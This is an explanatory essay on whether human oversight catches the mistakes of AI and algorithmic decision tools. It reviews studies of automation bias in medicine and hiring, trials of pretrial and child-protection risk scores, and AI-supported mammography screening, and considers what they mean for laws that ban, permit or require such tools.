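| 800 | 900 | 876 | 76 more mistakes |
| 800 | 950 | 898 | 98 more mistakes |
| 900 | 800 | 876 | 24 fewer mistakes |

When the AI improves from 900 to 950, the officer trails it by 52 claims instead of 24. A ban on advice would now do more damage than before, but a legislature that looked only for synergy would think that the case for advice had weakened.

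In the last row, the officer is more accurate than the AI, and its advice makes her less accurate. This is the result that would support a ban on grounds of accuracy. The rows could also describe a novice and an expert in the same office, using similar software that improves the novice's decisions and worsens the expert's, so a single rule for the whole office could be wrong for one of them.

Advice can do harm even when it contains useful information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the benefit of advice as the value of what it adds to the person's knowledge, minus the loss from using it badly. A common mistake is to treat the AI's advice as independent evidence when it is based on the same evidence the person has seen. If a manager and her software both rate an applicant highly because of one famous employer on his CV, she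 may take their agreement as confirmation and count that employer twice.

In Amin and colleagues' model, a person who makes this mistake still benefits from any AI, however weak, if she already has less than half of its information. If she has more than half, a weak AI makes her decisions worse. Suppose she has two-thirds of the AI's information, and her own evidence is as precise as the background knowledge she started with. The AI then makes her decisions worse until its information is about two-thirds as precise as her own evidence. Between that threshold and about 1.1 times as precise, she and the AI together do better than either alone. Above 1.1, the AI alone does best, but she still decides better with it than without it. If a person must make the decision, only the lower threshold matters. Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real occupations to future work, so a regulator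 could not yet calculate that threshold for hiring or bail.

An AI that is nearly useless alone can also be valuable as an adviser. In an example from the same paper, one person in a thousand has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the patient has about a 6.5% chance of having it, perhaps too low to justify treatment. If both flag it independently, the chance is about 83%. A hospital that tested the AI only on its own might reject a tool that its doctors could use well.

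All these comparisons count every mistake equally, which a legislature may not want to do. The benefits officer makes 200 mistakes without the AI's advice and 124 with it. Suppose 60 of the 200 were refusals of people who qualified, compared with 100 of the 124. She would then make fewer mistakes with the advice but leave 40 more people without money they were entitled to, and a legislature could reasonably prefer that she decide without it.

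## Can people catch an AI's mistakes?

If rules let an AI recommend refusing treatment or suggest a prison sentence as long as a clinician or judge makes the final decision, they rely on that person to notice when the AI is wrong.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) looks for evidence that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, as such policies assume. It surveys 41 policy documents, including laws, bills and official guidance. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, which roughly means that the official can reject the algorithm's advice, understands how the algorithm works and considers other information.

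Green found two flaws in these policies. One is that most research suggested people could not do the checking the policies require. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. In several experiments, when people departed from an algorithm's advice, their predictions usually got worse. Checking is also hard because agencies tend to buy an algorithm when it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it.

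The other flaw is that a promise of human oversight makes a bad algorithm look safe and shifts the blame when it fails. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the vendors bore more responsibility, and he would make agencies justify an algorithm before adopting it.

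The evidence since 2022 supports Green's view that people generally fail to catch an AI's mistakes. Green noted an exception in Pennsylvania, where child-protection staff overrode many of their tool's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people still decide better with AI than without it on average, and Green accepted that advice can improve predictions. If a benefits officer makes better decisions with an AI but misses most of its errors, there may be good reason to give it to her, but little reason to tell claimants that she will protect them from those errors.

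### What happens when researchers plant errors

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

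Doctors with the error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

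The 14 points are hard to interpret because nobody in this trial worked without AI. A doctor who spotted all three errors would still have received only three useful recommendations instead of six, and might have scored lower for that reason alone. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below a baseline, so some of the harm probably comes from the advice itself.

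Experienced specialists also miss planted errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

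These figures can't be used to estimate how many patients a real tool would harm. Dratsch's simulated AI was wrong in 30% of the later cases, and half of the altered recommendations in Qazi's trial contained errors. A hospital would hopefully not keep a tool that was wrong so often. A doctor reading a written case also can't examine the patient or ask a colleague, and no patient is harmed if she is careless. She might be more careful with a real patient, or less careful at the end of a long shift.

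### Overseeing a biased AI

Bias is harder to spot than a wrong diagnosis, because each recommendation may look reasonable on its own. If hiring software ranks one man above one woman, the manager learns very little about whether it is biased. She would need to see a pattern across many applicants, and she may be choosing only eight people to interview.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals who did get a warning. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals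 earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

One group chose without AI. Another used a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third used a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them its preferences.

The professionals followed the biased AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the biased AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. Telling people that an AI is biased therefore did not stop the bias from affecting their decisions.

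But the professionals did not follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI's overall grades for two applicants differed by two points, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals suffered from algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias. The advice still spread its bias to their choices, but they followed it too little to make those choices more profitable.

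In an American experiment, people followed a biased AI much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people with varying experience of hiring to pick three of five candidates for interview, with four minutes for each job. They compared how often participants chose white men and equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men for 16 jobs, ranging from computer systems analyst to housekeeper. Without AI, or with an unbiased AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time.

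People followed the AI's biased recommendations whether these favored white or non-white candidates. When the bias was most extreme, their choices were slightly less biased than the recommendations, HR Dive reported. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, and even people who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes followed them.

Since the candidates were equally qualified, participants had little reason to reject the AI's choice. The experiment shows how a biased tool could settle close calls, which are common in a pile of two hundred CVs, but not that a recruiter would pass over a clearly better candidate on the software's recommendation. Participants in the European study agreed with the AI much less, perhaps because they were paid for good choices, were warned about bias or had a different task. Neither experiment can separate these explanations.

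### Why mistakes get through

People often see an AI's suggestion before they have thought about the case themselves. In an experiment on medical students in the United Arab Emirates, summarised in UCSF's *CODEX Digest* (2026), researchers added believable but misleading information to patients' cases. Students who saw it early made more diagnostic errors and processed the rest of the case less thoroughly. The experiment did not involve AI, but an AI recommendation at the top of a file could anchor a doctor in the same way.

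Time pressure makes it harder to correct an initial mistake. Wilson's participants had less than a minute for each CV. But the flawed advice still lowered the scores of Qazi's doctors, who had more than twelve minutes for each case. Checking also takes knowledge and access to evidence, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

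People sometimes know that the advice is poor but have nothing better. In *Advised by an Algorithm*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) asked 1,565 people to estimate the number of dots in pictures that contained between 942 and 3,084. In each of 16 rounds, participants guessed, saw an algorithm's estimate and could then revise their guess. The algorithm counted dots only near the edges, so its estimate was far too low when the dots were concentrated in the middle.

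When the researchers explained how the algorithm worked, participants relied on it less but did not become more accurate. They seem to have realised that its estimate was too low without knowing the right number. Participants who saw the correct answer after every round did become more accurate, perhaps partly because the last answer gave them a sensible starting point for the next guess. Those who got both the explanation and the answers did no better than those who got neither.

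Walter wrote in The Parliament Magazine that people "do not learn to disregard poor algorithmic recommendations". The 2022 version of the paper, *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, likewise concluded that participants could not verify the algorithm's quality. The 2025 version is more cautious. It adds a group who saw pictures that suited the algorithm alternating with pictures that didn't. Given both an explanation and the correct answers, this group followed the algorithm more closely when its advice was good.

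Among participants who got neither explanation nor answers, even the "poor" advice was on average more accurate than their own guesses in 14 of the 16 rounds. Giving it some weight was therefore sensible, and people who followed it were not necessarily failing as overseers.

Feedback can mislead people when the AI affects which outcomes they see. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 doctors decided whether to give a new drug to 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The doctors learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered, but generally kept trusting the labels.

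Suppose a doctor gives the drug to 80% of the patients labelled sensitive and 50% of the others. About 60% of the first group will recover and 45% of the second, so the labels will look accurate, although the whole difference comes from her treating more of the first group. To find the error, she would have to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. In a second experiment by Vinas and colleagues, the drug had no effect, and the doctors failed to notice that too.

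A reviewer may also see the mistake and let it pass. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, points out that people may fear the consequences of overriding a system that later proves right.

### When mistakes are rare

This kind of oversight is harder when the AI is reliable, because people's attention can lapse. In 2018 a self-driving car in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for its operator to stop paying attention, and it alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision. A clerk reviewing benefit claims has more time to react, but her attention may also lapse.

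Even an alert reviewer can do harm by rejecting good advice. Suppose she catches and corrects 70% of an AI's mistakes, but also rejects 10% of its correct answers and replaces them with wrong ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

| AI's mistakes | Mistakes she corrects | Correct answers she spoils | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 210 | 70 | 160 |
| 20 | 14 | 98 | 104 |

She is equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones in both rows. With the bad AI she removes almost half the mistakes, but with the good one she creates five times as many as there were. To improve on the good AI, she would have to reject fewer than about 1.4% of its correct answers. In practice she would probably learn to reject its advice less often, but she would then catch fewer of its mistakes.

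An experiment with frequent planted errors can make human oversight look more useful than it would be with a reliable tool. It can also exaggerate the harm from automation bias, because people would see fewer errors to copy in ordinary work. Even with a reliable tool, a reviewer may be worthwhile if some errors are much worse than others. For example, a hospital might accept 98 unnecessary second scans to catch 14 missed cancers.

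Rejecting good advice is also a significant problem. The European professionals lost money by doing it, and *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which the AI alone outperformed doctors who could consult it. A remedy that only makes people more suspicious could lead them to accept less bad advice but reject more good advice.

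### What helps

Requiring people to decide before they see the AI's output may reduce anchoring, but it is not a reliable remedy. Green considers it promising and cites experiments in which it improved results. However, many of the clinicians studied by Campagner and colleagues decided first and then stuck to a wrong diagnosis.

Warnings about particular cases have some experimental support. In a second trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating, based on the average from three different language models.

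According to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah, the light was red if the models' average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and green only if that confidence reached 100%. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true gain could be quite small. These doctors got the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell from the trial which one helped.

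Planted errors may also be an easy test for such a warning. Other language models can probably detect many errors that researchers insert into good advice, but they may be less likely to detect ChatGPT's own mistakes, because they may make the same ones. The light would then turn green for a wrong diagnosis, giving the doctor even more reason to accept it.

Training is popular, but its benefits seem limited. Twenty hours of it did not protect the doctors in Qazi's first trial from the AI's mistakes, although the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse without it. Green reports that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it.

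Wilson and colleagues tried a different kind of preparation, a test of unconscious associations between race and status. People who took it before choosing candidates were up to 13% more likely to pick those who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The test seems to shift people's preferences rather than teach them to detect bias, so it would help against an AI that favours white men for well-paid jobs but could make decisions worse if the AI were biased the other way.

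The effect of an AI's explanations depends on their form. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Some worked alone, and the others saw either GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or its step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, while the other two formats did not clearly improve accuracy.

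When GPT-4's top answer was wrong, radiologists were most likely to give the same wrong answer if they saw a ranked list. Those who saw the list did so in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, the rate was about 30% for radiologists who saw the reasoning and about 31% for those who saw only a diagnosis.

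Spitzer and colleagues say that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct errors, but those last two figures are almost identical. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this difference, but it had no significant advantage when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

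The effect of an explanation also depends on who reads it. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which experienced primary care doctors resisted wrong AI advice better than medical students did. Xu, one of the researchers, suggested that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may take it as part of the evidence for the advice. A law that requires every AI tool to explain its advice could therefore help experienced doctors catch mistakes but make students more likely to believe them.

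## What happened when judges and child-protection workers were given risk scores?

In most experiments with planted errors, participants judged written cases, and their decisions affected no real person. Courts and child-protection agencies have used risk scores on real people for years, and in two American counties researchers randomly chose which cases came with a score. In one county, giving judges the score had no detectable effect on crime or missed court dates. In the other, giving child-protection workers the score seems to have kept some children out of hospital, even though the workers did not follow it closely.

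### What a pretrial risk score is

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release the person until the case ends, and on what conditions. The judge mainly weighs the risks that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A pretrial risk score estimates those risks from the records of earlier defendants.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a prominent example. Its formula uses nine factors, mostly past convictions and missed court dates, along with the person's age. It gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of new crime, and a warning flag for violent crime. A second formula combines these with local policy to recommend release or cash bail. The PSA does not use race, but it does use age, which is linked to race in American data on defendants.

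Such a tool is AI only in a loose sense. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, found that most tools in use seem to rest on older statistical methods. The PSA's designers appear to have estimated its weights with a standard regression and rounded them to whole numbers. The review identified only one tool in use that relies on more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Simulations have not consistently shown that machine learning predicts crime better than the older methods, perhaps because a few facts such as age and past convictions contain no complicated patterns for it to find.

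The tools predict better than chance, but not by a wide margin. If we pick at random one released person who went on to offend and one who did not, guessing would identify the offender half the time. In studies of six pretrial tools that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, the offender had the higher score in roughly 64% to 73% of such pairs.

A current language model could read the police report, summarise a long criminal record and answer the judge's questions. Trials of a nine-factor formula are therefore weak evidence of how accurate or persuasive such a model's advice would be. They are stronger evidence about things a better model would not change, such as a judge's aims besides predicting crime and how much a bail decision can affect what a defendant does.

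### The trial in Dane County

Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab tested the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The judge, officially a court commissioner, could release people on a "signature bond", a signed promise to return, or require cash bail. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and the judge received a printout of the scores and the recommendation only for even-numbered cases (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job and family.

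Imai and his co-authors analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. The judge granted signature bonds in about three-quarters of cases whether or not the score was available. They found hints that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky, but overall it had little effect on the decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

Counts from a slightly updated version of the same data, in a preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), show that the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the printout and 69.9% of cases without it. The score accounts for that difference of less than six percentage points. An inspector who had only the 75.5% figure could easily mistake the judge's agreement with the software for obedience to it.

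In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) examined whether the score reduced the judge's mistakes. They counted two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime, and requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed one if released without it. The score did not significantly change the rate of either, overall or for any of the racial and gender groups examined.

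Very few people made these decisions. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, their study of the child-protection trial, say that Imai's analysis evaluated only one judge, although the final report on the court trial refers to "commissioners" in the plural. Either way, the 1,891 cases provide very little evidence about how judges differ, though they provide a lot about defendants.

The article also covers only about 40% of the cases in the trial. The final report, summarised in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), found that the score did move decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the score was available, compared with 58% when it was not. But 28% of all defendants in the group with scores committed a new crime,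 compared with 27% in the group without. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

Danser and colleagues offer two likely reasons. The score was poor at separating risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, and bail itself seems to have had little effect on how defendants behaved. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would offend or miss court on a signature bond but not if they had to post bail, and that the rest would behave the same way under either. If that is right, even a perfect score could have prevented very little crime.

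### How one trial can compare three ways of deciding

Only some of a judge's mistakes can be counted. Suppose a judge without a risk score sees 1,000 defendants, gives 700 of them signature bonds and requires cash bail from the other 300. If 140 of the 700 commit a new crime, the judge was wrong about those 140. We can't count the mistakes among the 300, because we don't know what they would have done on signature bonds.

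This is the problem of selective labels, in which a decision determines which outcomes researchers see. They cannot safely assume that 20% of the 300 would also have offended, because the judge may have chosen those 300 based on threats described in the police report, which the researchers' data do not include.

Randomly choosing which cases come with a score avoids part of the problem. Suppose the judge sees another 1,000 defendants with scores and again gives 700 of them signature bonds, but this time only 120 commit a new crime. Because the choice was random, both groups should contain about the same number of people, N, who would commit no new crime if given a signature bond.

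| | Without the score | With the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 140 | 120 | 20 fewer |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 560 | 580 | 20 more |
| Unnecessary cash bail | N − 560 | N − 580 | 20 fewer |

The score prevented 40 mistakes, whatever N is. We don't know how many mistakes the judge made in either group, but a legislature deciding whether to allow the score needs to know only the difference between the groups. In Dane County, that difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

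The trial had no group in which the formula alone determined bail, but Ben-Michael and colleagues knew what it would have recommended in every case. Cases where the judge and the formula agreed do not affect the comparison. When the formula recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, the defendant's later behaviour showed whether the judge or the formula was right. The only cases in which the researchers could not tell were those where the formula recommended a signature bond and the judge required cash. For those cases, they calculated the best and worst results the formula could have had.

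In the group without scores, the outcome needed to compare the formula with the judge was missing in only 89 of 943 cases. In another 195, the judge was more lenient than the formula, and the outcome was known. The range of possible results was therefore narrow enough to be useful. The formula alone would have required unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge did, with no clear difference in how often it would have released people who went on to offend.

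Whether that makes the formula worse overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The judge was clearly better if an unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data do not show which was better. No weighting the researchers tried clearly favoured the formula.

They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, and asked it to choose. It too would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. This is weak evidence about today's AI, because Llama 3 is far behind current models and wasn't given the police officer's account, which the judge could read.

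A limitation that matters more for policy is that the method counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have offended on a signature bond, even if they would also have offended after posting bail. Danser estimates that most of them would have. A tool could therefore make the judge's decisions more "correct" in this sense without preventing many crimes.

### Why simulated gains may not reach the courtroom

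*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018), the best-known case for risk scores, is a simulation based on past arrests in New York City. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on those arrests and estimated that, if it had chosen whom to release, failures to appear in court could have fallen by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailing could have fallen by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear. The paper calls failure to appear "crime", and it was the risk New York law told judges to consider.

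The researchers also faced selective labels, since nobody knew how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They dealt with this partly by comparing lenient judges with strict ones who saw similar cases. If a lenient judge released 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge released 80, the researchers could let the model choose ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90. The outcomes for all 90 were known, so the researchers could check whether the model chose better than the strict judge had.

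This shows that the model's predictions contained useful information. But the simulated gains depend on someone acting on the predictions. Suppose a model recommends jailing 50 high-risk people whom the judge would release, and releasing 50 low-risk people whom the judge would jail. If the judge follows every recommendation, the jail population will stay the same and crime will fall. If the judge accepts all 50 recommendations to jail but only 10 of those to release, the court will jail 40 more people than before, even though the model is just as accurate.

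Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, and left judges free to ignore them. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges responded by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the scores' influence seemed to fade over time.

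One reason was age. The formula gave young offenders higher scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency and overrode those scores. The overrides are mistakes if the only goal is to prevent reoffending, but not to a judge who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old. Improving the formula would not resolve that disagreement. Simulations may overstate gains for the same reason, since they measure people's decisions against only one of the several goals those people had.

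Stevenson and Doleac found some evidence that racial disparities grew in the courts that relied on the scores most, compared with those that relied on them least, so judges' discretion did not clearly protect Black defendants. Checking the formula for bias is therefore not enough, since judges can respond to the same score differently for different defendants.

Overrides can also be valuable, depending on who makes them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, 2023) compared bail judges' overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Those judges seemed to use more of the relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to overreact less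 to striking events.

Discouraging overrides would be bad advice for one judge in ten, even though an average over all these judges would suggest it. The differences between judges are also a reason for caution about the Dane County trial, whose few decision-makers could have happened to include an unusually good or poor judge.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The tools studied were weak, and judges were mostly free to ignore them. Judges might defer more to a much more accurate model, but they would still sometimes want something other than the lowest predicted risk.

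### A score that helped without being obeyed

When someone in the United States reports that a child may be in danger, child-protection workers have a few minutes to decide whether to investigate. They cannot visit every family. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial to test whether a risk score helped workers choose which families to visit. The trial covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022.

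The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted how likely the authorities were to place the child in foster care within two years. The chance was below 0.5% for a score of 1 and 48% for a score of 20. The formula mainly used the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning. For each case, they heard the allegation read aloud, looked up the score if the family was in the group that had one, and talked until they agreed. They did not have to consult the score, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

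Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. This estimate is uncertain. If the score had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to abuse and neglect also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations, and the evidence for that drop is somewhat stronger (p = 0.046). Repeat reports about the same children did not fall significantly.

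The workers investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before. A regulator who judged the tool by how closely workers followed it would have concluded that it had no effect.

Child-protection teams chose different children to investigate when they had a risk score. Investigators found injuries on 6% of the children they visited when the team had no score, and on about 11% when it had one. The children whom teams with a score decided not to investigate also seem to have come to less harm afterwards, which suggests that these teams were better at recognising who was safe.

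Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' notes. When teams had the score, their notes more often mentioned siblings and custody, and more often used words such as "new" and "prior" that relate the allegation to the family's history. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, including those where the notes expressed uncertainty. The score may have spared workers from piecing together a long history and left them more time to think about what had just happened. But Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that seeing any number would have prompted the same discussion.

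They also report that the score reduced unnecessary investigations of Black families. Without the score, workers were far more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other children with similar scores. With it, the gap largely disappeared. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. An earlier draft reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities between groups of children, but that result depended on a software error. In the current version, the reduction is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

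The paper's claim that workers and the algorithm together outperformed either alone also needs some caution. The algorithm did not decide alone for any group of children, partly because the law requires workers to investigate some allegations whatever the family's history. Grimon and Mills simulated a policy of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Under realistic assumptions, workers with the score did slightly better than the simulated policy, but the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that the score helped workers (augmentation) is therefore better than the evidence that workers with the score outperformed the algorithm alone (synergy).

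A similar trial in another agency found a slight reduction in discussion time, but the pandemic disrupted the trial, and it was too small to detect effects on children's safety. The evidence for the Colorado result therefore comes mostly from one county, where teams knew what the score left out. An official working alone through many cases might use the same score quite differently.

Colorado's workers probably had two advantages over Dane County's judge. Their score summarized a history that could take much of a short meeting to look up, whereas a bail score summarizes a few facts about a criminal record. An investigation can also protect a child, while bail in Dane County seems to have had little effect on crime.

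### Barring, permitting or requiring scores

India's draft court rules would stop a judge setting bail from seeing a risk score at all. The Dane County trial gives little reason to think this would reduce mistakes, because the score did no measurable harm. But the trial also suggests that a ban there would have done very little harm, so a legislature that objects to risk scores on moral grounds could ban one like the PSA without losing much. The same ban in child protection could do considerable harm. If the Colorado estimate is right, taking the score away would mean about three or four more injury admissions for every 100 children reported.

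Permitting risk scores fits the Colorado result best, since workers there did well with a score they could disregard. But permission alone gives nobody a reason to stop using a tool that does not work. In January 2020, Dane County began supplying the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody, according to the memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). The Dane County Community Justice Council heard the trial's results four years later. The results showed no benefit, yet the council's *2024 Year in Review* still describes the PSA as a tool that commissioners may use to guide their decisions.

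A rule can require officials to look at a risk score or to follow it. Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Stevenson found in a 2018 study that pretrial release rose only slightly and the changes wore off as judges returned to their old habits. Requiring judges to look at a score evidently does not ensure that it keeps affecting their decisions.

Requiring judges and child-protection workers to follow the scores has even less support. In Dane County, it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills considered a rule requiring an investigation above a certain score, like one used by child protection in Pittsburgh. Among the highest-scoring children whom teams without the score did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so the rule might have protected some of them. Among similar children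 whose teams had seen the score, later harm was only about 0.1 standard deviations above average, because those teams had already identified most of the children the rule was meant to catch.

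## What happened when clinicians worked with AI?

Researchers have tested AI on far more people in medicine than in courts or child protection. AI has helped doctors find more breast cancers and bowel growths. In Kenya, a language model improved clinicians' decisions but had no measurable effect on their patients' health.

Many medical trials measure a stand-in, a result that researchers can see quickly and that usually goes along with what patients care about. For instance, a trial may count growths found in the bowel as a stand-in for cancers prevented. Legislators who rely on a stand-in can be misled if AI improves it without making anyone healthier.

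### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. Researchers in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or reading supported by AI. The software scored each woman's scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check.

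The counts below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
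| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers, raised almost no extra false alarms and did 44% less reading. But some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so the number of cancers found is only an indirect measure of benefit to patients. Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, matter more directly to patients. They tend to be more aggressive, and they include the ones that radiologists missed.

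In mammography screening, the interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the true effect could be anything from 35% lower to 18% higher (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The researchers set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and they did. AusDoc's headline overstates this result, because the drop could be due to chance.

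Two randomly chosen groups of this size should contain about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other, at screening or in the two years after it. Chance may explain part of the difference. If it doesn't, most of the 76 extra cancers would have gone undiagnosed for at least two years without AI. Some would probably have been found at a later screening, when they were harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. Nobody knows how many were of each kind because, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

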